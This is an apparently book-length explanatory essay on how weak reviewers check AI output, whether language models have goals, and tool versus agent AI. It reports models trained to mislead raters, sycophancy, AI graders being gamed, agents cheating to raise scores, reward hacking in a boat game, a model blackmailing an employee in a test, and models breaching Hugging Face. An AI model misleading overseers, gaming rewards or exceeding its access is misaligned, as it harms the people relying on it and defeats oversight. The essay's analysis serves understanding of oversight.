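Relying on a machine may also weaken the checker's skills over time. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń's team on doctors who used AI to look for growths in the bowel. Once the doctors were used to the AI, they found precancerous growths in about 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 per cent before they started using it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop.

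### How many errors get past a reviewer?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong reports and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. That leaves 40 wrong reports and 855 good ones, so 4.5 per cent of the accepted reports are wrong. If the reviewer knows less about the subject and catches only 20 per cent of the wrong reports, 80 of them get through along with the same 855 good ones. Then 8.6 per cent of the accepted reports are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10 per cent with no review.

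In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and r the share of good work the reviewer rejects, then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

When c equals r, this reduces to e, so a reviewer who is as likely to reject a good report as a bad one only adds delay.

A catch rate of 20 per cent is realistic. In the first of the puzzle studies, people who consulted the assistant rejected 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. If they reviewed the 1,000 reports equally well, 8.7 per cent of the reports they accepted would be wrong. If they did as well as people who received reward and feedback, 6.5 per cent would be wrong. People might do worse in practice, because half of the assistant's answers in the experiment were wrong, and it is harder to stay alert for errors that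 occur one time in ten.

A better model can make up for a weak reviewer. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports are wrong and the reviewer catches 20 per cent of them, 1.7 per cent of the accepted reports are wrong, a smaller share than the good reviewer achieved with the worse model. But the reviewer cannot easily tell that the model is this good. They reject 53 reports, of which 49 were fine, and they don't know which 49. Someone who assumed that all the reviewer's decisions were right would put the model's error rate at 5.3 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and would miss the 16 errors among the accepted reports.

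### Training on approval

A weak reviewer does more damage if developers also use their verdicts in training. Training a model on people's rankings of its answers rewards approval as a substitute for correctness. The difference hardly matters if the rankers can tell which answers are right, but otherwise training also rewards whatever makes a wrong answer look right.

The reviewer who catches 20 per cent of errors accepts 95 per cent of good reports and 80 per cent of bad ones, so being right raises a report's chance of approval by 15 percentage points. Suppose a confident tone and a few impressive references would raise a bad report's chance by 17 points, to 97 per cent. Training on this reviewer's approval would then favour those changes over getting the answer right. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because the training algorithm makes whatever earned approval more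 likely.

Wen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage or to a programming problem was correct. After the training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. People with more time or knowledge would have caught more errors, but raters are often short of both.

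A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the reward that had limited flattery. Users noticed the flattery within days, but they would have taken much longer to notice that a model had become better at defending wrong tax advice.

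Developers now use AI models to grade many answers, which saves human effort but means the model is trained to satisfy an AI grader instead of a human one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not an experiment, but it is consistent with what we would expect if the grader has blind spots.

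### Can anyone judge a research plan?

Experienced researchers often judge plans, but they rarely learn whether a plan they rejected would have worked. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied such judgements in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing harm. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals answering 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a defence scores well in tests but new attacks still get through after release. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

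At first, the researchers hardly agreed at all. If one of them preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53 per cent of the time, and tossing a coin would give 50. Discussion alone did not help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. But it reached 68 per cent for judgements in which the researcher had strong confidence after the discussion. Talking a proposal through may have shown people which of their opinions they had good reasons for, and some had simply misread the text the first time. (The 68 per cent comes from only 65 comparisons.)

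Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals, keeping only confident judgements in which one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well people would do, they took scores for each pair from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one. These scores agreed with the first researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

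Some of the models' mistakes have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, although they and the researchers had both been told not to. This mattered less on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and on those Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web.

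A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. The test measures agreement with experienced researchers, so a model with much better judgement than theirs could get the same low score as a model with much worse judgement. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This standard still rewards a model for proposing what people were about to do anyway, and it counts a brilliant idea as a miss if no researcher had it.

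### When success has a score

In the same month as *TASTE*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much better result for AI in the same field in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and giving in to a user's false belief. Existing tests could measure each of them. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and an extra test they didn't know about showed whether an improvement carried over.

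For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety were given up to eight hours to come up with methods. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20 per cent. If the untrained model had scored 40 out of 100, the agents' method would have raised its score to 91 and the researchers' to 52.

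The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents revised theirs constantly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten problems in the hidden test. Starting from a researcher's idea made no difference to how well the agents did.

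*TASTE* asked models to predict which of two plans was better, and most did no better than guessing. Chen's agents didn't need to predict this because every attempt was scored, so they could try 150 methods at about $4 an hour each and keep whichever scored highest. The councillors can't do the same, because they get no such score and can make their buses free only once.

Models may still be good at the parts of research between choosing a plan and raising a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political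 scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

People also have to choose what the score measures. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for handing over "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can measure, to give researchers more time to decide which numbers are worth raising. A poor choice can waste all the effort that follows. If the council told an agent to maximise bus journeys, free fares would score very well, even if every new passenger used to walk.

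Finding out what the agents did can be hard too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* covers three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read through them often got the wrong impression. Models sometimes cheated openly to raise their score, and the researchers struggled to predict when.

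### What can help the weaker checker?

One option is to have a second model check the work. In the earlier example, the good reviewer let through 40 wrong reports and 855 good ones. If a second reviewer with the same rates made mistakes independently of the first, 16 wrong reports and about 812 good ones would remain, and the share of errors would fall from 4.5 to 1.9 per cent. But if the second reviewer missed exactly the errors the first had missed, all 40 would remain, and the share would rise slightly to 4.7 per cent because the second reviewer would also reject some good reports.

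Real models fall between these cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that AI agents often share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training methods and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Anyone who counts ten agreeing reports as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The main risk the paper describes is that developers could combine many such reports into an assessment that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI tries to mislead them. A second model from another company should help more than a second copy of the first, especially if the user asks it for objections before showing it the first model's conclusion.

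In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a person who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the debating models could read. They chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, against 60 per cent without one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, which are closer to real disputes. People judged these claims more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser.

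Khan's debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had more firm facts to rely on than the councillors would have. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and found that debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

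A dishonest debater can also build an argument out of so many steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. It proves that honest debaters can win without vastly more computing power than their opponents. The proof assumes that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, an assumption that may not hold for messy policy questions.

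The councillors can split an argument into separate claims without any debate. The case for free buses might depend on the claims that fares bring in only $2 million a year, that free travel attracted many new passengers elsewhere, that most of those passengers had previously driven, and that the town has enough buses to carry more people. The councillors can check the first claim against the council's accounts and ask its timetable office about the last. The claim about drivers needs the most care, because the benefit to traffic depends on it. Reading the model's written reasoning can't replace these checks, because that text can leave out what led to the answer.

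Splitting an argument into claims also shows how quickly doubt adds up. If an argument needs four claims to be true, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. A councillor who found each claim fairly convincing could easily feel more confident than that in the conclusion. But splitting covers only the claims in the argument, so it won't reveal that the report never compared free buses with spending the same $2 million on more frequent ones.

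People are more likely to notice such a gap if they form their own view first. The councillors could each write down what they would do with $2 million for transport, and why, before anyone opens the model's report. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this approach with 199 people who made decisions with help from an AI. Some had to decide before they could see its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, people using these designs were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who were shown the AI's answer with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard the most.

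## Does a language model have goals of its own?

A language model can mislead a town council about buses without caring whether anyone rides them. People who call a model a tool usually assume that it has no goals of its own, and so doesn't care about anything. Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" (GeekWire, 2023). He wasn't calling it harmless, and at the same hearing he agreed that powerful AI should face as much regulatory scrutiny as nuclear reactors.

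Whether he was right depends on what counts as a goal, and people who disagree about it are often using the word differently.

### Three meanings of "goal"

In one sense, a goal is a felt desire, which only a conscious being can have. A thirsty dog, for example, wants water, and presumably the wanting feels like something to the dog.

A satnav has a goal in a plainer sense. It stores a destination, and if the driver changes the destination, the directions change too. A goal of this kind is an internal representation that steers behaviour, and a system can have one without caring whether it is achieved. Engineers can look for the representation and alter it to test whether it steers behaviour.

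The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a third sense, which doesn't require looking inside the system. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat something as if it had beliefs and goals, predict what it will do, and check the prediction. In one of his examples, a critic complained that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing like this was written in the program's code, but the complaint was useful to anyone playing against it because it described a real pattern in the moves. On this view, something has a goal if assuming it has one makes its behaviour easier to predict.

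Theories of agency divide in a similar way. As *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains, the standard theory is that agency depends on mental states. Under a rival account, minimal agency, an agent only needs to be distinct from its surroundings, able to start actions by itself, and guided by goals or norms in its behaviour. A bacterium swimming towards sugar probably qualifies under the second account but not the first.

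### It is only mathematics

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI has no goals. He described it as "math – code – computers" that people build, own, use and control. He argued that AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to struggle for survival, so it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. His premises are that a language model is only a computation run by people and that only living things have goals.

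The first premise is true, but it gives the argument little support, because a brain also follows physical laws. If an exact physical description of a system ruled out goals, people wouldn't have any either. Someone could answer that a simulated storm gets nobody wet, so a computation that resembles thinking may involve no feeling. That is a serious reply about felt desires, but it doesn't apply to the other two senses of "goal", because a computer that "only simulates" a chess player still wins real games.

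The second premise is plausible if "goals" means felt desires, but false if it includes the kind of goal a satnav has. Andreessen moves from one sense to the other without saying so. Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, noticed a related shift. Early on, Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, but when he discusses danger, he describes AI as just code.

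Some of the best-known opponents of treating language models as agents don't use this argument. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say there is no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have the capacities of an intelligent agent, since human brains have them. They object to the claim that current models have them.

Knowing what each part of a system does doesn't always show whether the whole system has a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses a simple learning system with two parts. A "critic" predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and an "actor" chooses the action, which changes the state of the world and therefore the reward. A standard test for incentives suggests that neither part alone has an incentive to manipulate that state. But the paper proves that the two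 together count as a single agent whose goal is reward, which explains why the whole system does have that incentive. A language model agent also combines parts, a model that predicts tokens and software that carries out what the model writes. The proof doesn't cover agents like that, but it is a reason to be cautious about concluding that a system has no goals because its model "only predicts the next word".

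Andreessen also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. It was fair to ask for one in 2023, and the two senses of "goal" that don't involve feelings make it possible to provide one.

### It does nothing until someone asks

Altman gave a different reason in September 2025, when Tucker Carlson asked him in an interview whether AI was alive. "They don't do anything unless you ask," he said, according to the transcript in The Singju Post, and he added that they have no sense of agency or autonomy. On this view, something with goals of its own would sometimes act on them without being asked, and a language model never does.

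A chatbot computes when a request arrives and stops when it has finished the answer, so it has no continuing train of thought in which to plot between requests.

The point that a language model acts only when asked is weaker for agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as ones that persist over long periods, build up experience, and decide when to act instead of only responding to requests. Simple scheduling software can give a model the appearance of initiative by starting it every hour with an instruction to read the inbox and deal with whatever has come in. The person who set up the schedule may have forgotten about it months ago. An agent can also work for a long time on a single request. The agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research worked for up to 48 hours.

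Even if every run did begin with a fresh request, the system could still have goals during the run. A locksmith who leaves the shop only when a customer calls still has a definite goal at the customer's door. A chess program waits for someone to click "new game", but anyone playing against it would do better to treat it as trying to win. Altman's remark only addresses who starts a system, which doesn't settle what guides it afterwards.

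### Its goals come from outside

A more careful version of the no-goals view is that agents pursue goals, but the goals are not their own. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026), by Eric Xing and collaborators, distinguishes "agentic" from "agentive" systems. An agentic system's competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around it. In an agentive system, the goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning are all part of the system itself, and only this counts as genuine agency. Products sold as coding agents or AI co-scientists are agentic, so on this view they have no goals of their own.

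There is good evidence that people supply the main goals. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) states that no software agent yet sets its own goals without some overall goal that its developers fixed in advance. Companies also set limits on how their models behave. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told Carlson that philosophers and ethicists advise on OpenAI's code of behaviour for its models, but that he and the board make the final decisions.

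Still, a goal that came from outside can become one's own. Most people got their goals from some mixture of evolution, parents, school and advertising, and nobody concludes that they have no goals of their own. Xing and collaborators partly avoid this problem by asking where a system's goals are now, rather than where they came from. But when developers train a model to refuse certain requests, the tendency to refuse becomes part of the model's weights and remains if someone removes the surrounding software. By the paper's own test, then, at least some of a model's limits are already internal.

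A goal given to a model can also lead it to form intermediate goals that nobody asked for. Suppose the baker tells an agent to reduce what she pays for flour. The cheapest wholesaler shows its prices only to registered customers, so the agent opens an account in her name. She might have objected, but the account is a sensible step towards cheaper flour. She couldn't have predicted it just from a list of the goals she gave the agent.

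Training can also instil dispositions that no one chose. For example, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, but OpenAI was trying to do something else, so it is strange to say that people gave the model this goal.

The argument still supports a narrower but important claim, that present systems don't take up projects of their own the way a teenager takes up the guitar. The reason an agent is working on a flour bill at all traces back to a person. The argument gives much less assurance about how an agent will carry out the project it has.

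### It can't question the plan

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, make the most philosophical of the four arguments. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the earlier text began. They argue that when people's plans go badly, they can ask whether the plan made sense in the first place, and that doing so makes the plan theirs and makes them responsible for it. A model, they argue, can only continue the plot, so its plans are never its own. They apply this argument to two famous incidents, a test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee and a breach in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. In their view, these incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence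 and are not evidence of rogue AI.

They also think the usual fear of a rogue AI is contradictory, because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to outwit everyone but too stupid to notice that its instructions have become absurd. In their view, a truly general intelligence would stop to consider what the instructions were for.

The argument about the contradiction assumes that a system with some intellectual abilities will have the others too, but recent experience suggests otherwise. Claude helped Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis, presumably without needing to ask whether proving it was worthwhile. If a system can be that good at mathematics without the capacity that Archer and Suhendra describe, it could also be very good at breaking into computers without it. A system that can't question its plan is not obviously safer than one that can. This is consistent with the essay, whose subtitle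 includes the warning that the AIs "still pose risks".

The "plot extender" account is also hard to test. Models sometimes point out that a task makes no sense, or that the user probably meant something else. Archer and Suhendra could reply that stories are full of helpful assistants who object, so a model that objects is only continuing the plot. But a person who objects at work may also be doing what conscientious employees are known to do. If no behaviour could distinguish real questioning from imitation, the argument is about ownership and responsibility, and it does not settle what the system will do.

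In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) sets a similar standard. She was replying to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intentionality, regulate its own actions, and reflect on itself, and that machines can't currently do this. She doesn't say how to test for these abilities. A coding agent that writes a plan, tests its code and changes the plan when the tests fail seems to show forethought and self-regulation, so her claim must be that real forethought takes more than this. Much of her essay argues that people ought to treat AI as something that stays under human control and serves human purposes. Someone could agree with this and still think that the systems have goals, which might even be a reason to keep them under control.

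Farrell and colleagues class language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use information other people have produced, rather than as agents. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy, and a model does something comparable for text. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. Farrell and colleagues say people see chatbots as agents because they have always understood complicated things through characters in stories, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

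This is a useful picture of a chatbot, and it doesn't make models seem trivial, since print and markets changed the world. It fits agents less well, because an agent can take actions such as ordering flour, which a library catalogue can't do. Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi have nevertheless kept to the view in *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the earlier argument that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Little follows from this view about safety, since the markets they compare models to have no goals and still crash.

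### What researchers have found by testing and looking inside

The best evidence about whether a language model has goals comes from giving it a task and studying both what it does and what happens inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on mazes. The model received the whole maze as text and moved one step at a time towards a marked square. Rotating the maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal did not significantly change how well the model did.

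In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. Random moves would have been right perhaps a quarter to a half of the time, since usually one or two of the four directions shorten the route. Supposing that the model "wants" to reach the goal therefore predicts its behaviour very well, which is all that Dennett's sense requires. Getting the key was also clearly an intermediate goal. The researchers had explained what keys and doors do, and the model worked out that it needed a key.

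Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves in these mazes, but three-quarters of them were towards the key, though some would have been by chance. When there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

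Nobody told the model to collect keys. The most likely explanation is that keys in stories and games are nearly always there for someone to pick up, and a system that extends plots would have learned this. Collecting keys is also a disposition that nobody chose and that interferes slightly with the task, and someone relying on the agent would care more about this than about where the disposition came from.

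The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, and an observer couldn't tell from its moves alone whether it had stopped aiming for the goal or just got lost. Arghal and colleagues therefore used probes, small programs that learn to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a model as it runs. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, and plans several moves long. The internal numbers held more of the map and the longer plan before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. The model's actions mostly fitted the recovered map.

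However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To show that a representation steers behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, they could detect a representation of "rabbit" as a likely last word. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit", so the planned ending had been shaping the words that led up to it.

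That goal lasted for one line of verse, and Marks and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model that the systems used to score AI answers have odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. A single goal of pleasing the scorers predicted this new behaviour better than a list of habits would have. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model, and three found the goal, partly by examining the model's internal representations.

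So language models do have goals in both the satnav sense and Dennett's. Researchers don't yet know whether the models people use every day have lasting goals that nobody intended. The goal in the maze came from the prompt, the goal in the poem came from a request for a rhyme, and Marks's team deliberately gave its model the hidden objective. These studies show that such goals can exist and that researchers can sometimes find them, but not how common they are.

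### "A real and mysterious creature"

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that reads almost like a reply to Altman's testimony. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in a dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people have turned on the light and found "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He accused some people of spending a great deal of money to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

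In his introduction to the published speech, Clark recalls being asked whether his argument depended on AI systems being truly self-aware. He answered that this was "not load-bearing at all". He is frightened because something complicated happens inside these systems that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict. His policy views are the same whether a model that acts as if it knows it is a tool has any awareness or is only playing a part.

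Clark's main example is a program that no one would argue has an inner life. OpenAI trained it in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game, with the score as its reward. The boat circled a spot in the middle of the course where it could hit the same high-scoring barrel repeatedly, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. People had chosen the reward, so in one sense the goal came from outside, but the program learned to collect points rather than win races as they had wanted. Clark thinks that training a language model to satisfy a complicated measure of helpfulness is the same problem.

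The boat example supports a more modest conclusion than the word "creature" suggests. It shows that training can produce a system with a goal its makers didn't want. Such a system can be "math", as Andreessen says, and still be a real problem. The boat's behavior wasn't mysterious, because anyone who watched the video could see what it was doing and why. Clark's word "mysterious" is fair for language models, which are much harder to understand. His claim that models develop more complicated goals as they become more capable is an impression from his own experience, and he gives no measurements in the speech.

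Altman and Clark disagree less than they appear to. Altman was talking about who starts and controls the system, and Clark about whether its makers can predict what it will do. A system can act only on instructions and still carry them out in a way nobody expected.

### Consciousness is a separate question

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued for years that people will mistake AI for a conscious being. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) called the debate over whether AI can really be conscious a distraction, because the illusion was enough to start campaigns for AI rights. Suleyman (2026) was more definite in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, stating that AIs are not conscious and have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations".

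These two claims need different evidence. A being might conceivably have experiences without wanting anything, and a satnav has a destination but, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences. Suleyman's main scientific argument is about consciousness and felt preferences. He says that living things have to keep their bodies stable to survive, that feelings probably evolved to help them do it, and that language models have no bodies to keep stable. He admits that the science isn't settled. Even if he is right, his argument has no bearing on whether a model contains a plan that steers its output, so Lindsey's team could have run the rabbit experiment without taking a view on consciousness.

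Anthropic says in its published constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, that it is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Suleyman's second argument is that a model trained on this document will express the same uncertainty, so its doing so is no evidence that it has an inner life. This seems right, and for the same reason, if a company trained its model to say firmly that it feels nothing, the denial wouldn't be evidence either.

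Suleyman thinks AI can be hard to control even though it isn't conscious. He calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity an immense challenge, and he cites the Hugging Face breach as a sign of what agents can already do. He fears that a model that learns in training that it may deserve rights will act as though it is entitled to freedom. He returned to the subject in an interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covered in December. His fear makes sense only if training can give a model something that works like a motive. Such a motive wouldn't be innate, and the model might feel nothing, but anyone trying to switch the model off would have to take the motive into account.

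## Will capable AI stay in the role of a tool?

Even a system with goals could work as a tool if it only proposed actions and people decided whether to carry them out. A capable system built this way is called tool AI. Researchers have argued since 2012 about whether advanced AI would take this form and how safe such systems would be.

### The 2012 argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the passage reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a tool and an agent share a first step: "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D". The tool's second step is to "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly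 manner", including the likely results and the other actions that scored well, while the agent's is to "Execute Action A".

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A route's score doesn't depend on whether the driver follows it, so tricking the driver would not improve the score. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate scoring from executing in nearly all software. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, and said the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He complained that the Institute simply assumed AGI would be an agent.

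Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute, replied a month later. As LessWrong's *Tool AI* summarises the exchange, he argued that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. Finding the fastest route is easy for Google Maps because it has a map of the roads and "fastest" is simple to define. A general planner would also need to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions of every kind, search among more plans than it could check, and explain its choice. A mistake in any of these could produce a dangerous plan. For example, if the program chose its explanations by how good the outcome would be, it might give a false one because the user would then carry out the plan it had scored highest.

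Yudkowsky also doubted that people could inspect the plans. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of continuations. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold as predicted. And he disputed that tools were the default, since a car adjusts its fuel mix and a factory robot welds a door without human approval.

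Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, focused on the tool's summary of its plan. A real plan would consist of steps such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, and people would depend on the tool to explain where those steps led. The tool's designer would have to define a good summary. If a good summary is one that people later agree was good, the summary of a plan that changed people's minds by force would meet the definition. One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed a system whose workings nobody could see, while Karnofsky had meant a transparent one. The objection was reasonable in 2012, but today's language models are much closer to the system Armstrong assumed.

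### Speed and learning

The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons why people would choose agents over tools. Agents win in the market because they don't have to wait for people, who are slow, and they learn better because they can choose their own data and computations.

Each improvement in AI models makes it more tempting to remove human supervision. Suppose an agent needs 2,000 actions to move a company's customer records to a new system, and each action takes 3 seconds. Without supervision, it finishes in 1 hour 40 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, the job takes about 18 hours 20 minutes, including almost 17 hours of human attention. A model ten times as fast would finish the unsupervised job in 10 minutes, but the supervised one would still take about 16 hours 50 minutes. Gwern connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule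 in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time.

The company could require approval only for risky actions. If 40 of the 2,000 actions were risky, approving them would take 20 minutes. But something has to pick out those 40, and if the agent does it, the person is relying on the agent's judgement again.

People can add mistakes as well as delay. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players team up with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, and later they picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to continue.

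Gwern also argues that a system that chooses its own data has an advantage over one that learns from whatever people give it. Suppose engineers want to know what load breaks a certain kind of shelf, and know only that it is between 0 and 1,000 kg. If they can choose each load after seeing the last result, they can halve the range every time, and ten tests narrow it to about 1 kg. With ten loads picked at random, the remaining range would average about 170 kg. Gwern lists many other useful choices a system can make, such as which parts of a question to concentrate on and how long to compute. He adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

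Most of these choices are compatible with Karnofsky's definition. A model that concentrates on certain words in a question has done nothing outside the computer. The conflict arises when learning requires an experiment, but Karnofsky answered that the tool can recommend which data to collect and explain why, and people can collect it. Waiting for a person's approval adds almost no time to a drug trial that takes years. It adds 17 hours to a series of 2,000 quick tests, so the learning argument depends largely on the speed argument.

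### Can intelligence and agency be separated?

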